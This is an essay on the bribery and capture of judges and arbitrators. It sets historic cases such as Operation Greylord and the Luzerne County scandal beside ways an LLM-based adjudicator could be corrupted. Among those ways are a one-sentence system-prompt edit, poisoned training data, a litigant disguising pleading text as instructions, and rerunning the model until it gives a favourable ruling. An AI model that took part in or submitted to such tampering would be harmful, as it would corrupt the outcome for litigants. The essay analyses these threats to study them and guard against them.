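# Corruption and capture of algorithmic judges and arbitrators compared with human ones

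## What would it mean to corrupt an algorithmic judge, and where do algorithms already decide cases?

An adjudicator is whoever makes the binding decision in a dispute, such as a judge, an arbitrator, or the panel that settles disputes between buyers and sellers on an online marketplace. An algorithmic adjudicator is software that makes that decision, or drafts it for a human who normally approves it. The newest ones run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, which take in text and produce text.

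Courts have adopted such software largely because they have more cases than their judges can read. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, reports that Brazil had about 83.8 million open cases in 2023 and that the average judge there closes more than 2,000 a year. The usual argument for the software is speed, but it also changes how a court can be corrupted. People bribe human judges, and powerful parties gain lasting influence over them. A program can't take a bribe, but people train it, buy it, instruct it and give it documents, and any of them may have a stake in who wins. Whether software makes courts harder or easier to corrupt depends on what those people can change and whether anybody would notice.

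### Corruption, capture, error and bias

Corruption is the abuse of decision-making power for private gain, as when a judge sells a ruling. Capture is one interest's lasting control or influence over the decision-maker, with or without payment for any single ruling. Error is a wrong result that nobody sought. Bias is a consistent lean in one direction. Buckland's *AI, Judges and Judgement* defines algorithmic bias as systemic, repeatable errors in a computer system that create unfair outcomes, a definition that does not require a motive.

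A small dispute shows how these differ. A café owner orders a cold-storage unit for delivery by 1 June. It arrives on 20 June, and she claims €3,000 for lost trade. The supplier's lorry had broken down, and the supplier points to a clause that excuses delay caused by "transport disruption". Sensible judges could disagree about whether the clause covers a breakdown of the supplier's own lorry. Suppose that a language model decides the case and the café owner loses. This could have happened in at least four ways.

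- The model took the delivery date to be 20 May and found no delay. This is error, and it could as easily have hurt the supplier.
- The model learned from decades of rulings in which suppliers had lawyers and small customers had none, so it reads such clauses generously. This is bias. It will recur in the next case, though nobody planned it.
- The supplier paid a technician at the arbitration company to add one sentence to the model's instructions, saying that "transport disruption" includes breakdowns of a supplier's own vehicles. This is corruption.
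- Nobody paid for anything in this case. But the suppliers' trade association sends the arbitration company thousands of disputes a year, and the company, anxious to keep the custom, has settled on software whose readings suit suppliers. This is capture.

The last three can produce identical rulings, so a reader can't tell from the ruling alone whether a model is biased or corrupted. Telling them apart requires evidence of what people did, such as payments, emails, and the log of who changed the instructions and when.

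Bias can also become corruption without any change to the software. Suppose the arbitration company tests its model, finds the lean towards suppliers, and leaves it there because the trade association asks it to. This is corruption because someone now gains by keeping the lean in place. Without such a person, a biased model is unfair but not corrupt. Suppliers who merely benefit from a lean they don't know about haven't corrupted anything. A company that suspects a lean and profits from never testing for it is a harder case, but probably closer to corruption than to bias.

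COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American judges, is the standard example of bias. Buckland cites an investigation which found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, white defendants were half as likely as defendants of colour to have been labelled high-risk. This is evidence that the scores were skewed, but not that anyone paid for one.

The anti-corruption organisation Transparency International makes much the same distinction. Its working paper *Addressing Corrupt Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines corrupt use as intentional abuse of AI systems for the private benefit of people entrusted with power, and distinguishes it from unintended consequences. The paper is about the public sector, and its definition fits a minister or a court official better than a private arbitration company. It fits a litigant who tricks a model worst of all,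 since he holds no entrusted power. A lawyer would call him a fraudster, but the café owner loses her €3,000 whether the act is called fraud or corruption.

An essay from the same organisation, *Bribes for bias*, uses the term "algorithmic capture" for manipulating an AI system so that it systematically favours one group. It argues that bribing an official usually buys an exception to the rules, whereas bribing a developer changes the rules themselves. In the café dispute, a bribed human judge would have rejected one customer's claim, but the added sentence defeats the claim of every customer whose supplier's lorry breaks down. The essay takes its examples from software for public procurement and fraud detection. Its argument is based on how such systems work, and it cites no documented case of a bribed developer.

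### Three degrees of replacement

The damage that a bent system can do depends on how much of the judge's work it has taken over.

Some software only informs a human judge, with a risk score, a summary or a research memo. The Michigan Supreme Court has used a tool called Learned Hand since summer 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026). Court attorneys in Riverside County, California, mainly use it to write research memos for judges, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026).

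Other software drafts the ruling and a human approves it. In February 2026 half a dozen civil judges in Los Angeles began testing Learned Hand, which can draft a tentative ruling partly from samples of the judge's own writing. The court requires the judge to review and edit the draft. In September 2026 Abu Dhabi introduced a platform for its criminal courts that recommends decisions as well as drafting judgments. The court says the recommendations do not bind the judge, according to *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department launches first phase of Judicial AI Platform* (2026), a report from the state news agency, WAM. *UAE Ministry of Justice leads shift towards agentic AI* (2026), in Gulf News, describes a similar system shown by the country's federal justice ministry, in which software supports five of the seven stages of a case review and judges handle the other two alone.

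Software that decides cases alone is still very rare in public courts, and the evidence for the examples commentators offer is weak. Buckland mentions an Estonian plan for "robot judges" in small claims, but cites only a 2019 magazine article about what the ministry was exploring. Ferrari and colleagues repeat another article's claim that a "robojudge" in Hangzhou can decide e-commerce, product liability and copyright disputes, but they add that it is unclear how far software assists judicial decisions there overall. Rules also restrict the use of such software. A March 2025 resolution by Brazil's National Council of Justice forbids judges to base a ruling solely on AI output or to ask a generative system what they should decide. Satterthwaite (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, her report as the United Nations' Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers,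 holds that the right to an impartial tribunal requires access to a human judge.

Private dispute resolution has fewer such obstacles because the parties to an arbitration agree by contract to let a private adjudicator decide, and courts enforce the result with little review. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator has a human validate its output, while ventures such as Arbitrus and experiments with model judges on blockchains are meant to work without one.

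A judge who signs a software-written draft without reading it has let the software decide, and this can easily go unnoticed. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant in Nevada alleged that a state judge had left an entire ruling to AI. A federal judge dismissed his lawsuit without determining whether the allegation was true, because judicial immunity protects judges from being sued over their rulings (Tom's Hardware, *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*). In Quebec, the courts have annulled an arbitration award that appeared to be substantially the work of AI, according to *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026).

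A judge who does read the draft may still rely on it. Nathan Hochman, the district attorney of Los Angeles County, told the Los Angeles Times that a tentative ruling greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position, even when a human clerk wrote it. Judges in China face more direct pressure to follow software. According to Ferrari and colleagues, the national system FaXin, which is officially only advisory, sends an alert for supervisory review whenever a judge departs from its recommendation, and the record counts in the judge's performance review.

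Figures on AI use don't help much to sort courts into these degrees. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Harry Surden, a law professor, told a conference at Stanford that over 60 per cent of American federal judges had used AI at least once in their work. That could mean a single summary. At the same conference, a San Diego judge described a survey of 135 colleagues to which only 10 to 12 per cent replied; most were unwilling to discuss the subject. An international survey by UNESCO in 2023, which Satterthwaite cites, found that up to 44 per cent of people working in justice systems had used AI for their work, while 9 per cent said their organisation had issued guidelines.

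### How a language model arrives at a ruling

A language model is a very large formula that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next fragment of a word). The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them.

Most of the information in the model comes from pre-training. The developer, the company or agency that trains the model and decides when it changes, collects text and has the model predict each word from the words before it. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p* (the natural logarithm), where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the true word, so it is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of words. The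 trained model can plausibly continue a contract or a judgment, and its reading of "transport disruption" reflects the collected texts. The developer can therefore change later rulings by choosing those texts, and outsiders can do so to a smaller extent by publishing material that the developer collects.

After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, the developer gives it examples of good answers, has people or other models grade its attempts, and adjusts the weights towards the answers that score well. The grading rules involve value judgments, such as whether a ruling should follow the letter of an exclusion clause or what a small customer would have understood by it. A rule that rewards one approach will shape thousands of later rulings without appearing in any of them. The developer's staff control this stage, and so does a court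 or government that trains its own version. Brazil's labour courts, for instance, have a system called ChatJT, trained on their case law.

Nobody can read a model's finished weights the way they would read a statute. Suttle writes that even the designers have only the vaguest sense of how a model reaches a particular conclusion. Whoever holds the file of weights can alter or replace it. The developer usually holds it when a court uses the model over the internet, and could switch versions between hearings. If the court has downloaded a model whose weights are public, its own technicians hold the file.

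Before it processes any case, the model receives a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the parties often can't see. The operator, meaning the court, arbitration body or platform that runs the model on real disputes, may write these instructions itself or leave them to a vendor. One vendor, Learned Hand, has a contract worth roughly $314,000 with the court in Los Angeles. It combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a draft ruling there involves three developers as well as the vendor. Learned Hand says that it tests for bias and accuracy, but CalMatters reported in May 2026 that the company had not yet published any results. Someone can alter a system prompt with one sentence, like the one the supplier paid for in the café dispute, without the engineers and computing power needed to alter the model's weights.

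The model then receives the case file, which includes the claim, the defence, the contract and the delivery note. The operator's software may add statutes and earlier rulings from a database, so whoever decides what the database holds has some influence over the outcome. Ferrari and colleagues raise this point about China's system for matching similar cases, since nobody has fully accounted for the judgments missing from the public record. The litigants supply most of the remaining text. Their pleadings enter the model in the same stretch of text as the operator's instructions, separated by markers, so a dishonest litigant can try to pass off part of a pleading as instructions.

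The model then writes the ruling one word at a time, drawing each word at random according to the probabilities, so the same file can lead to a different winner on a second run. Suttle cites a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which the same models, given the same facts and law, often reached different conclusions on hard legal questions. A corrupt clerk can exploit this randomness without altering the model. If each run of the café case has a 0.4 probability of favouring the supplier, independently of the others, a clerk who runs it five times will get at least one ruling for the supplier with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent, and can file that one. Operators can usually turn off most of the randomness, but somebody has to check that they did. Where a human signs the ruling, that person can also change the result.

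### Who might bend it

Satterthwaite passes on a warning from the UN Secretary-General that governments and private companies can both undercut judicial independence through the design, training and deployment of court software. Adding the parties to the dispute makes four who might bend an algorithmic adjudicator:

- the developer, which shapes the weights and can replace them, together with any vendor that builds a court tool on its model;
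- the state that buys or commissions the system, which can influence its training, its standing instructions and the freedom of judges to depart from it;
- the contracting party, usually a company, that writes into its contracts which arbitration body or which model will decide a dispute;
- the litigant, who writes part of the text from which the model produces its ruling.

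## How are human judges and arbitrators corrupted, and what holds it in check?

Most of what we know about bribed judges comes from those investigators caught. This makes it hard to measure how honest human courts are, which we need to do to compare them with software. But the known cases do show who paid, what they got, and how long the bribery stayed hidden.

### Bribes paid case by case

Operation Greylord was an undercover FBI investigation of the courts in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. According to the FBI's *Investigations of Public Corruption* (2004), prosecutors indicted 92 officials, among them 17 judges, 48 lawyers, 10 deputy sheriffs and 8 policemen, and convicted nearly all of them.

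Judges have taken bribes in cases ranging from traffic offenses to homicide. *Corruption in Our Courts* (Pahis, 2009) covers 38 American judges who lost their posts or went to prison over bribery between 1967 and 2000. One Greylord judge, LeFevour, fixed more than 2,500 traffic cases. Prosecutors charged him with making over $100,000 from them in ten years, or around $40 a case. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bracy v. Gramley* (1997), reproduced by FindLaw, another judge, Thomas Maloney, took $4,000 to $5,000 from the mother of a man accused of beating someone to death with a lead pipe. Maloney acquitted the man of felony murder and convicted him only of voluntary manslaughter.

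Pahis treats a bribe as a trade in which both sides weigh gain against risk. Let *S* be the value of winning, *p* the party's chance of winning honestly, *R* the chance that a higher court reverses the ruling, and *r* the chance that the authorities discover the bribe. A party who buys a guaranteed win gains *S*(1 − *p*)(1 − *R*)(1 − *r*). He will pay up to that amount minus *rC*, where *C* is his loss if the bribe is discovered. The judge will accept anything above *rD*, where *D* is her loss in salary, reputation and years in prison if it is discovered. They can agree on a bribe only if his maximum exceeds her minimum.

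Suppose, using invented figures, that the supplier has an even chance of defeating the café owner's €3,000 claim without a bribe, that higher courts reverse one ruling in ten, and that one bribe in twenty is discovered. Discovery would cost the supplier €10,000 and the judge €500,000. The supplier would then pay at most about €780, while the judge would want at least €25,000, so they would not make a deal. Now suppose the supplier has a thousand such disputes before the same judge, and the chance of discovery rises to one in two because a thousand suspicious rulings are easier to notice. The supplier would pay up to €670,000, and the judge would accept anything over €250,000. A lasting arrangement can therefore be worth the risk even when each ruling is worth very little, which probably explains how a traffic court became so corrupt.

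The formula leaves out conscience, which Pahis adds as a further deterrent. Neither side knows how strongly conscience deters the other, so whoever makes the first offer risks being reported to the police. Judges often reduced this risk by using intermediaries. At least 15 of the 38 dealt through bailiffs, clerks, policemen, friends or others, and the first person a Greylord jury convicted was a deputy traffic court clerk who carried bribes to judges. Once a lawyer had a connection, he could use it for years. One witness, Joseph McDermott, testified that he had bribed 24 judges and paid one of them between 200 and 300 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He Is Called ‘One of Most Corrupt Men’ in City*.

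Hundreds of people must have known about the corruption, yet Greylord's lead prosecutor said he knew of no lawyer who had come forward voluntarily. Accounts of how the investigation began differ. In *Operation Greylord*, Hake (2017), who was a young Chicago prosecutor at the time and later an FBI agent, traces it to a 1975 wiretap on gamblers. Agents heard a lawyer boast that he could pay judges to get the gamblers off. The lawyer became an informant but always found an excuse not to record a judge. Pahis instead credits a disillusioned judge who went to the FBI and wanted nothing in return, and both accounts could be true. In 1980 the FBI sent an agent with a law degree to Chicago to pose as a defence lawyer, and agents and prosecutors began to stage fake cases. Judge Easterbrook (1985), who wrote an appeal ruling on one of the convicted judges, notes that some of the counts against that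 judge grew out of such cases.

Of the 20 investigations in Pahis's sample, 10 began because someone already in trouble with the law had information to trade. Six of those began when criminal defendants, in return for a lighter sentence, reported the judge they had arranged to pay. A company that bribes a judge in a contract dispute has no sentence to reduce, so it has less reason to talk. The sample contains 70 corrupt rulings in criminal cases and 38 in civil ones, although state courts hear criminal and civil cases in a ratio of about 11 to 9. Pahis concludes that much civil bribery goes unnoticed. His civil evidence is thin, since it covers only five judges, three of whom sat on the same court and dealt with the same briber. But his reasoning seems sound, and it matters here because arbitrators decide civil disputes.

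Discovered bribes can also mislead the public about which kinds of case are more corrupt. Pahis imagines thirty cases in which a bribe is easy to detect and thirty in which it is harder. Judges know the difference, so they take bribes in ten of the easy cases and twenty of the hard ones. If the authorities discover 20 per cent of the bribes in the easy group and 10 per cent in the hard group, the public learns of two bribes in each, and the two groups look equally corrupt.

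Bribery may also have harmed defendants who paid nothing. William Bracy, whom Maloney sentenced to death in 1981, argued that the judge was harsh with people who had not bribed him, to avoid looking suspiciously lenient. The Supreme Court agreed that this would violate the constitution if Bracy could prove it, and allowed him to look for evidence. Proof is difficult because a judge who sells acquittals could just as plausibly be lenient with everyone to look consistent. In a later case about Maloney, a federal appeals court did not require proof of bias. It gave the defendant, Gacho, a new trial because Maloney's fear of prosecution made such a bias too likely, according to the ABA Journal's *Defendant gets new trial without having to prove bribe-taking judge was biased*.

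### Payment for a steady pattern of rulings

In Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, two judges took money from people who wanted children held in detention. Judge Fuentes (2013) describes the scheme in *United States of America v. Mark Ciavarella, Jr*. Mark Ciavarella sat in the county's juvenile court. His colleague Michael Conahan became president judge in January 2002, with authority to sign contracts for the county. The two arranged a lease under which the county would pay a new private detention centre $1.314 million a year, and they kept county officials from seeing the lease.

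The builder, Robert Mericle, paid the judges $2,147,600 in "referral fees" for this centre, a second one and an extension. Robert Powell, who co-owned the centres, paid them another $733,500. Most of Powell's money was labelled as rent and marina fees for a flat in Florida and went through a company the judges had set up with their wives, while $143,500 came as cash in boxes. Ciavarella kept track of how many beds were full. When he and Conahan wanted more money from Powell, they went over the number of children Ciavarella had sent him.

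In 2003 Ciavarella ordered 330 children into placement. This was 22 per cent of all juvenile placements in Pennsylvania, though his county had less than 3 per cent of the state's population. In *Wallace v. Powell*, a later ruling on damages, Judge Conner quotes these figures from a state commission and describes some of the hearings. One man remembered that his lasted 42 seconds and led to about ten months in placement.

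A statistician could have spotted Luzerne County, but probably could not have told from the figures that anyone was paying Ciavarella. The county was already an outlier before Mericle offered him money in July 2001. According to a chart in Conner's opinion, between 42 and 59 per cent of children in placement in Luzerne County from 1997 to 2000 had waived their right to a lawyer, against 3 to 6 per cent statewide. Ciavarella had a reputation as a "zero tolerance" judge and seems to have enjoyed it. The payments gave him a reason to stay harsh and ensured there were detention beds to fill.

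This also made bribery hard to prove. Ciavarella argued that he had never traded a child's detention for a payment, and Powell himself testified that he had paid because the judges demanded it. The jury acquitted Ciavarella of bribery and extortion but convicted him on 12 other counts, including racketeering, mail fraud and false tax returns, and the court sentenced him to 28 years in prison. The appeals court overturned one of the mail fraud counts. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court authorised the dismissal of every case in which Ciavarella had found a child delinquent between January 2003 and May 2008, without trying to work out which rulings the money had changed. The dismissals included the cases of children who had lawyers and children he never sent to Powell's centres. The ABA Journal's *Ex-judges ordered to pay more than $200M to victims of juvenile detention* reports that they covered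 about 4,000 convictions of more than 2,300 children, and that Conner ordered the two judges to pay more than $200 million in damages.

Some bribes are paid per ruling. David Daugherty, who decided disability claims for the American Social Security Administration, received $400 from a lawyer, Eric Conn, for each decision in favour of one of Conn's clients. Conn earned $5,000 or more per case from the benefits, as Judge Easterbrook recounts. A prosecutor can match such payments to rulings. In Luzerne County the payments were tied to buildings and demands for money, so there was no list of payments for individual rulings.

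### Arbitrators who depend on repeat customers

A consumer usually goes to arbitration once, if at all, while a bank may bring thousands of cases. As a repeat player, the bank can reward an arbitration company with more business or take its business elsewhere. It also writes the contract that determines where disputes will go.

The National Arbitration Forum was an American company that handled large numbers of disputes over credit card debt. Lori Swanson, Minnesota's attorney general, sued it on 14 July 2009. According to Courthouse News, she alleged that a hedge fund, Accretive, had invested tens of millions of dollars in the Forum and effectively ran it, and also owned Mann Bracken, a debt-collection law firm. Mann Bracken and its affiliates filed 125,000 of the 214,000 consumer debt claims the Forum processed in 2006, or 58 per cent. If she was right, one investor had a financial interest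 in both the company that judged the claims and the firm that brought most of them. In 2008, Forum officials had refused to tell reporters whether Accretive owned a stake, according to BusinessWeek's *Minnesota sues a credit arbitrator, citing bias*.

The Forum denied the allegations but settled within days. It agreed to stop administering consumer and employment arbitrations from 24 July but kept other work, such as disputes over internet domain names (Ballard Spahr's *NAF Agrees To Exit Consumer Arbitration Business* (2009)). The head of its administrative arm said it could not afford to go on defending itself, and that consumers would face slower and costlier courts (MPR News' *'Neutral' credit dispute arbitrator to cease operations* (2009)). Because the case settled before trial, Swanson's account remains an allegation.

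The Forum's best defence was its claim, reported in American Banker's *Minnesota Files Lawsuit Against Arbitration Company*, that lenders won 93.8 per cent of debt cases in arbitration and over 96 per cent in court. If the two sets of cases were alike, arbitration was no worse for debtors. But these were the company's own figures, and even if accurate they are weak evidence of whether its arbitrators were captured. Most people whom a bank pursues over a card debt probably owe it. A captured arbitrator and an honest one would both rule for the bank in those cases. They would differ only in the few where the debtor had a good defence, and those cases barely affect the overall win rate.

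Alexander Colvin, in *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011), used case reports that California law requires the American Arbitration Association to publish. Employees won less often, and won less money, against employers that had several cases in the reports than against employers that had one. This may be because large employers have better lawyers and settle the claims they expect to lose, so Colvin also looked at cases in which the same employer met the same arbitrator again. Employees did worse in those too. That is closer to what capture would produce, but it doesn't show that any arbitrator changed a ruling to please an employer, because the employer may have gone back to an arbitrator who had honestly agreed with it before.

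Firms can tilt arbitration in their favour through the choice of arbitrator alone. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2018), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, examines disputes between American investors and brokerage firms, in which both sides choose arbitrators from a list that a computer draws at random. This let the researchers compare the arbitrators who were chosen with the others on the list. Arbitrators with a record of favouring the industry were clearly more likely to get the case. Firms know these records better than investors do, so they are better at removing the names that would hurt them. Egan and colleagues argue that this gives arbitrators who want work a reason to lean towards the industry, even if no firm asks them to. A company that often goes to arbitration might choose between AI models in the same way.

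### Adjudicators who hold a stake in the result

When people bet on events in a prediction market, someone has to settle disputes about what happened. Polymarket, one of the largest such markets, sends disputed bets to a system called UMA. Holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote on the answer, and more tokens give a holder more votes. According to Hochgürtel's *Guessing Is Not Judging*, the majority decides, and the system rewards holders for participation that counts as honest, which in practice means voting with the majority.

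This design does not stop people from voting on markets they have bet on. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist, gives an example in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. People bet over $200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit to a particular event. He came to a NATO summit in what the BBC and other outlets called a suit, and the market at first resolved to "Yes". Token holders disputed this, and the result became "No". Hall objects that large token holders resolve contracts they have bet on, but he does not identify anyone who did so in this market. He wrote the article for an investment firm, to argue that language models should replace such votes.

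A large token holder can decide a vote without holding a majority. Suppose one person holds 30 per cent of the tokens voted and votes "No" because he has bet on it, while the other voters favour "Yes" by 60 to 40. "No" wins with 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40, or 58 per cent. The reward for agreeing with the majority makes this worse. Other voters who expect the large holder to win will earn more if they join him, whatever they think of the case. Hochgürtel argues that such votes are not arbitration, because the voters try to guess what others will choose rather than what is right.

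Hall notes that critics have complained of similar conflicts of interest in the older market for credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out when a company defaults. Committees of large financial firms vote on whether a default has occurred.

### What surveys of bribery can measure

Surveys don't depend on discovered cases, because they ask people directly. In a 2007 Transparency International survey, which Pahis cites, 2 per cent of people in the United States and Canada who had dealt with the courts in the past year said they had paid a bribe. Pahis estimates from this that Americans pay over a million bribes a year in their judicial system. The estimate is uncertain because it assumes that the two countries are equally corrupt, and it also includes payments to police, prosecutors and jurors. If one respondent in a hundred mistook an ordinary court fee for a bribe, half of the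 2 per cent would be error.

Asking people about bribes they have paid works best for measuring petty bribery, where a clerk or a judge asks an ordinary person for money. Researchers can compare the answers across countries if respondents understand the questions the same way and feel equally safe answering them. Other surveys measure how corrupt people think their institutions are, and the results partly reflect news coverage. The United States ranked twentieth and Canada ninth in Transparency International's 2007 index of perceived corruption, but those rankings are little evidence of how often American judges take money.

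Surveys of the public would have missed most of what this section describes. The families in Luzerne County paid nobody and did not know that anyone had. Someone who loses a lawsuit because her opponent bribed the judge can't report a bribe she doesn't know about, and the opponent has no reason to report it. A debtor before the National Arbitration Forum would not have known who owned it. A low survey figure is therefore good evidence that judges rarely ask ordinary people for money, but very weak evidence that nobody has captured the court.

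### How the traditional safeguards work, and where they fail

Random assignment stops a party from choosing a judge who takes bribes. If one judge in ten takes bribes and the court assigns cases by lot, a party hoping to bribe a judge gets a corrupt one a tenth of the time. Otherwise, he has to risk offering a bribe to a judge who may report him. This protection fails when the person who runs the draw is corrupt. One lawyer in Pahis's sample bribed a supervising judge to send cases to the judges he wanted. In Luzerne County, an earlier president judge had taken Ciavarella off the juvenile court, and Conahan put him back. Many courts now use software to assign cases, but people can manipulate that too. Arbitration mostly doesn't use random assignment, because parties value the right to choose their arbitrators.

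Written reasons make absurd rulings risky to sell, because the losing party and other lawyers can check whether the result follows from the evidence and the law. But judges have considerable discretion, and a careful corrupt judge sells only rulings that an honest judge might have made. In a murder case he had taken a bribe to fix, Maloney admitted a dying man's statement as evidence, then found it unreliable and acquitted the defendant, which looks like ordinary caution in the record. Token voters give no reasons, and a 42-second hearing leaves little time for any.

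An appeal lowers the value of a bribe, because the briber may lose what he bought. Appeal courts often sit in panels of three, so a briber needs two judges, either of whom might talk. All 38 judges in Pahis's sample took their bribes as trial judges, though there are few appeal judges. But appeal judges look for legal mistakes and seldom examine the trial judge's motives. Illinois's highest court affirmed Bracy's convictions and death sentence twice. Maloney sold acquittals, which American prosecutors generally can't appeal. A child without a lawyer is unlikely to appeal. In arbitration, courts review so little of the decision that an appeal offers almost no protection.

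Recusal means that a judge with an interest in a case must step aside. American federal law requires it whenever somebody might reasonably question the judge's impartiality. Recusal works well for known interests, such as shares or relatives, but it depends on disclosure, and a corrupt judge doesn't disclose. Ciavarella and Conahan filed false statements of their finances from 2003 to 2007, and between 2004 and 2008 they presided over several trials in which Powell, Mericle or the detention centres were parties. An arbitration company that wants future business from a bank has that interest in every case the bank brings, so an individual arbitrator can't remove it by stepping aside.

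Secure tenure protects judges from being punished for unwelcome rulings, and good pay gives them more to lose. In Pahis's terms, both raise *D*, and with it the lowest bribe that a judge will accept. Consistent with this, three of the largest bribes in his sample, between $85,000 and $150,000, went to federal judges, who have better pay and more prestige than state judges. The sample offers little evidence that better-paid judges take fewer bribes. Federal judges took only 5 of the more than 2,800 bribes he counted, or 0.2 per cent, while federal courts handle 2 per cent of cases, but most of that gap comes from LeFevour's traffic tickets. Without them, the federal share is about 1.4 per cent. Tenure also makes corrupt judges hard to remove, and Congress once went fifty years without impeaching a federal judge. Arbitrators have the opposite problem, because they earn fees case by case and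 their customers might punish them for a ruling.

Prosecutors can charge judges whom nobody else can remove, and can offer leniency to whoever talks first. In all three of the large rings in Pahis's sample, corrupt judges testified against colleagues. Deterrence depends on discovery, though, and at least 29 of the 38 judges had sold rulings before the ones that led to their downfall. Judicial disciplinary bodies did much worse than prosecutors, starting only 2 of the 20 investigations. After Greylord, a special commission in Cook County concluded that Illinois's disciplinary bodies should look for misconduct instead of waiting for complaints, according to Illinois Periodicals Online. Criminal law provides very little protection against the influence of repeat customers. A bank that sends more cases to an arbitration company whose rulings it likes has paid no bribe, and it has probably committed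 no crime unless somebody proves an agreement about the rulings.

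## Is an algorithmic adjudicator harder to bribe than a human one?

A briber needs someone who wants what he offers and can deliver the ruling. Software has no desires, so several writers have argued that nobody can bribe it. Most of them have ties to companies that would profit if courts and businesses believed this, but the argument is serious.

### The argument that nobody can bribe software

Thomas Maloney, the Chicago judge who sold acquittals, wanted money, and people could approach him in private. A language model has no bank account or debts, and no income to lose if a bank takes its business elsewhere. Parties can't approach it in private, because whatever they tell it arrives as text that the operator can keep. The operator can also run a case again, whereas nobody could have had Maloney retry the same murder with a defendant who hadn't paid. Someone who suspects that a model favours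 suppliers can give it the café owner's file with the parties' names changed, a thousand times if necessary.

Even Transparency International, whose essay is mostly a warning about corrupt uses of AI, grants that moving government services onto computers limits corruption by leaving officials less discretion.

Andrew Hall put forward a detailed proposal in January 2026, in the a16z crypto article that criticises votes by holders of UMA tokens. One of his examples of a hard case is Venezuela's presidential election, on which traders had bet more than $6 million when the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner and the opposition alleged fraud. Hall wants a method that meets four criteria:

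- resistance to manipulation, so that nobody can swing the result by bribing whoever decides it or tampering with the sources;
- reasonable accuracy, which allows for some mistakes but not for systematic ones;
- transparency in advance, so that traders know how the market will settle a question before they bet on it;
- credible neutrality, so that traders have good reason to believe the method favours nobody.

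His solution is to choose the judge before anyone bets. Whoever creates a market specifies the exact version of a language model, the exact prompt it will receive and the sources it may consult. These choices go on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly and that is very hard to alter. Traders can read them and stay away if they don't like them. After the event, the chosen model runs with the stored prompt, and its answer determines who gets paid.

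Hall argues that his scheme does well on all four criteria. The model has no stake in the result, and anyone can read the prompt. An attacker would have to corrupt the sources or plant material in the training data long in advance, and Hall thinks either would cost more than bribing a voter and be less certain to work. Accuracy is the least settled criterion, since experiments are still under way. He thinks traders can tolerate a model's mistakes if the mistakes are predictable, because traders can allow for them when they bet. Hall works with the research lab of a16z, an investment firm with holdings in cryptocurrency, and advises blockchain protocols, so people he works with could profit if markets adopted his scheme.

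The scheme would stop the cheapest fraud in the café dispute, in which the supplier paid a technician to add one sentence to the model's instructions. If the contract had publicly fixed those instructions when the café owner signed it, a later addition would not have counted, and she could have read any earlier addition before signing.

Fortuna Arbitration launched Arbitrus, an AI arbitrator for disputes over private contracts, in February 2025. According to LawNext's *Is Arbitrus.ai the First True AI Judge?* (2025), the company promised to cut the average cost of an arbitration from $100,000 to $10,000 and to deliver "consistent, unbiased decisions within 72 hours". Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, write that the software "physically cannot be partial", whereas a human arbitrator may favour repeat customers without anyone noticing. They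 concede that someone could program Arbitrus to favour companies, but argue that the bias would be visible in the code. Gandall is Fortuna's chief executive and McLaren its chief technology officer, so the paper is partly an advertisement.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue more cautiously that developers can "in principle" make AI decision-makers transparent, auditable and free of the personal biases that lead people into corruption. To show how widely people believe this, they cite Albania's government, which claims to have appointed an AI agent as minister for public procurement as part of its anti-corruption reforms. But they add that algorithmic bias makes AI less impartial than many people expect, and ask who would answer for a flawed ruling. All four authors work at Google DeepMind, which develops language models. Their claim is about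 what developers could build, so it helps a litigant only if the developer did build the model that way and lets auditors examine it.

### What the Arbitrus test measured

Gandall and McLaren have built and tested their system, Arbitrus. It ruled on 100 hypothetical disputes, using short briefs that a language model wrote for both sides. Human researchers checked whether each ruling contained invented facts or cases, answered the question in dispute, and cited relevant law. They found no invented facts or cases, no unanswered questions and two irrelevant citations.

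None of these checks shows whether the right side won, because the researchers had no correct outcomes to compare the rulings with. They also didn't give the disputes to human arbitrators, so the test doesn't support the paper's claim that Arbitrus performs just as well as human arbitrators. Respondents, the parties being sued, won 66 of the 100 cases, including 10 of the 12 insurance disputes. Gandall and colleagues acknowledge that this could indicate a structural bias, but think it more likely that respondents tended to have the stronger legal case. It's hard to know which explanation is right because the disputes were invented.

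One insurance ruling is more informative about bribery than the totals. A company claimed $1.2 million from its insurer after a fire, and the insurer blamed poor maintenance. Arbitrus ruled for the insurer, relying on an Oregon case, *Palmrose*. According to the ruling, the claim in *Palmrose* failed because the insurer did not belong to a state guaranty association, which has nothing to do with maintenance. Yet the graders recorded no irrelevant citation in any insurance dispute. Reviewers who approve a ruling whose reasons don't support its result would probably also approve one that somebody had paid for.

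Arbitrus's design adds to this worry because, according to a footnote in the paper, conventional statistical models pick the winner and language models write the opinion. Someone who altered the statistical models might therefore get a fluent opinion in favour of whichever side he chose. The test included no attempt at tampering, and the paper leaves deliberately misleading facts and invented precedents to future research.

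### The people around the model

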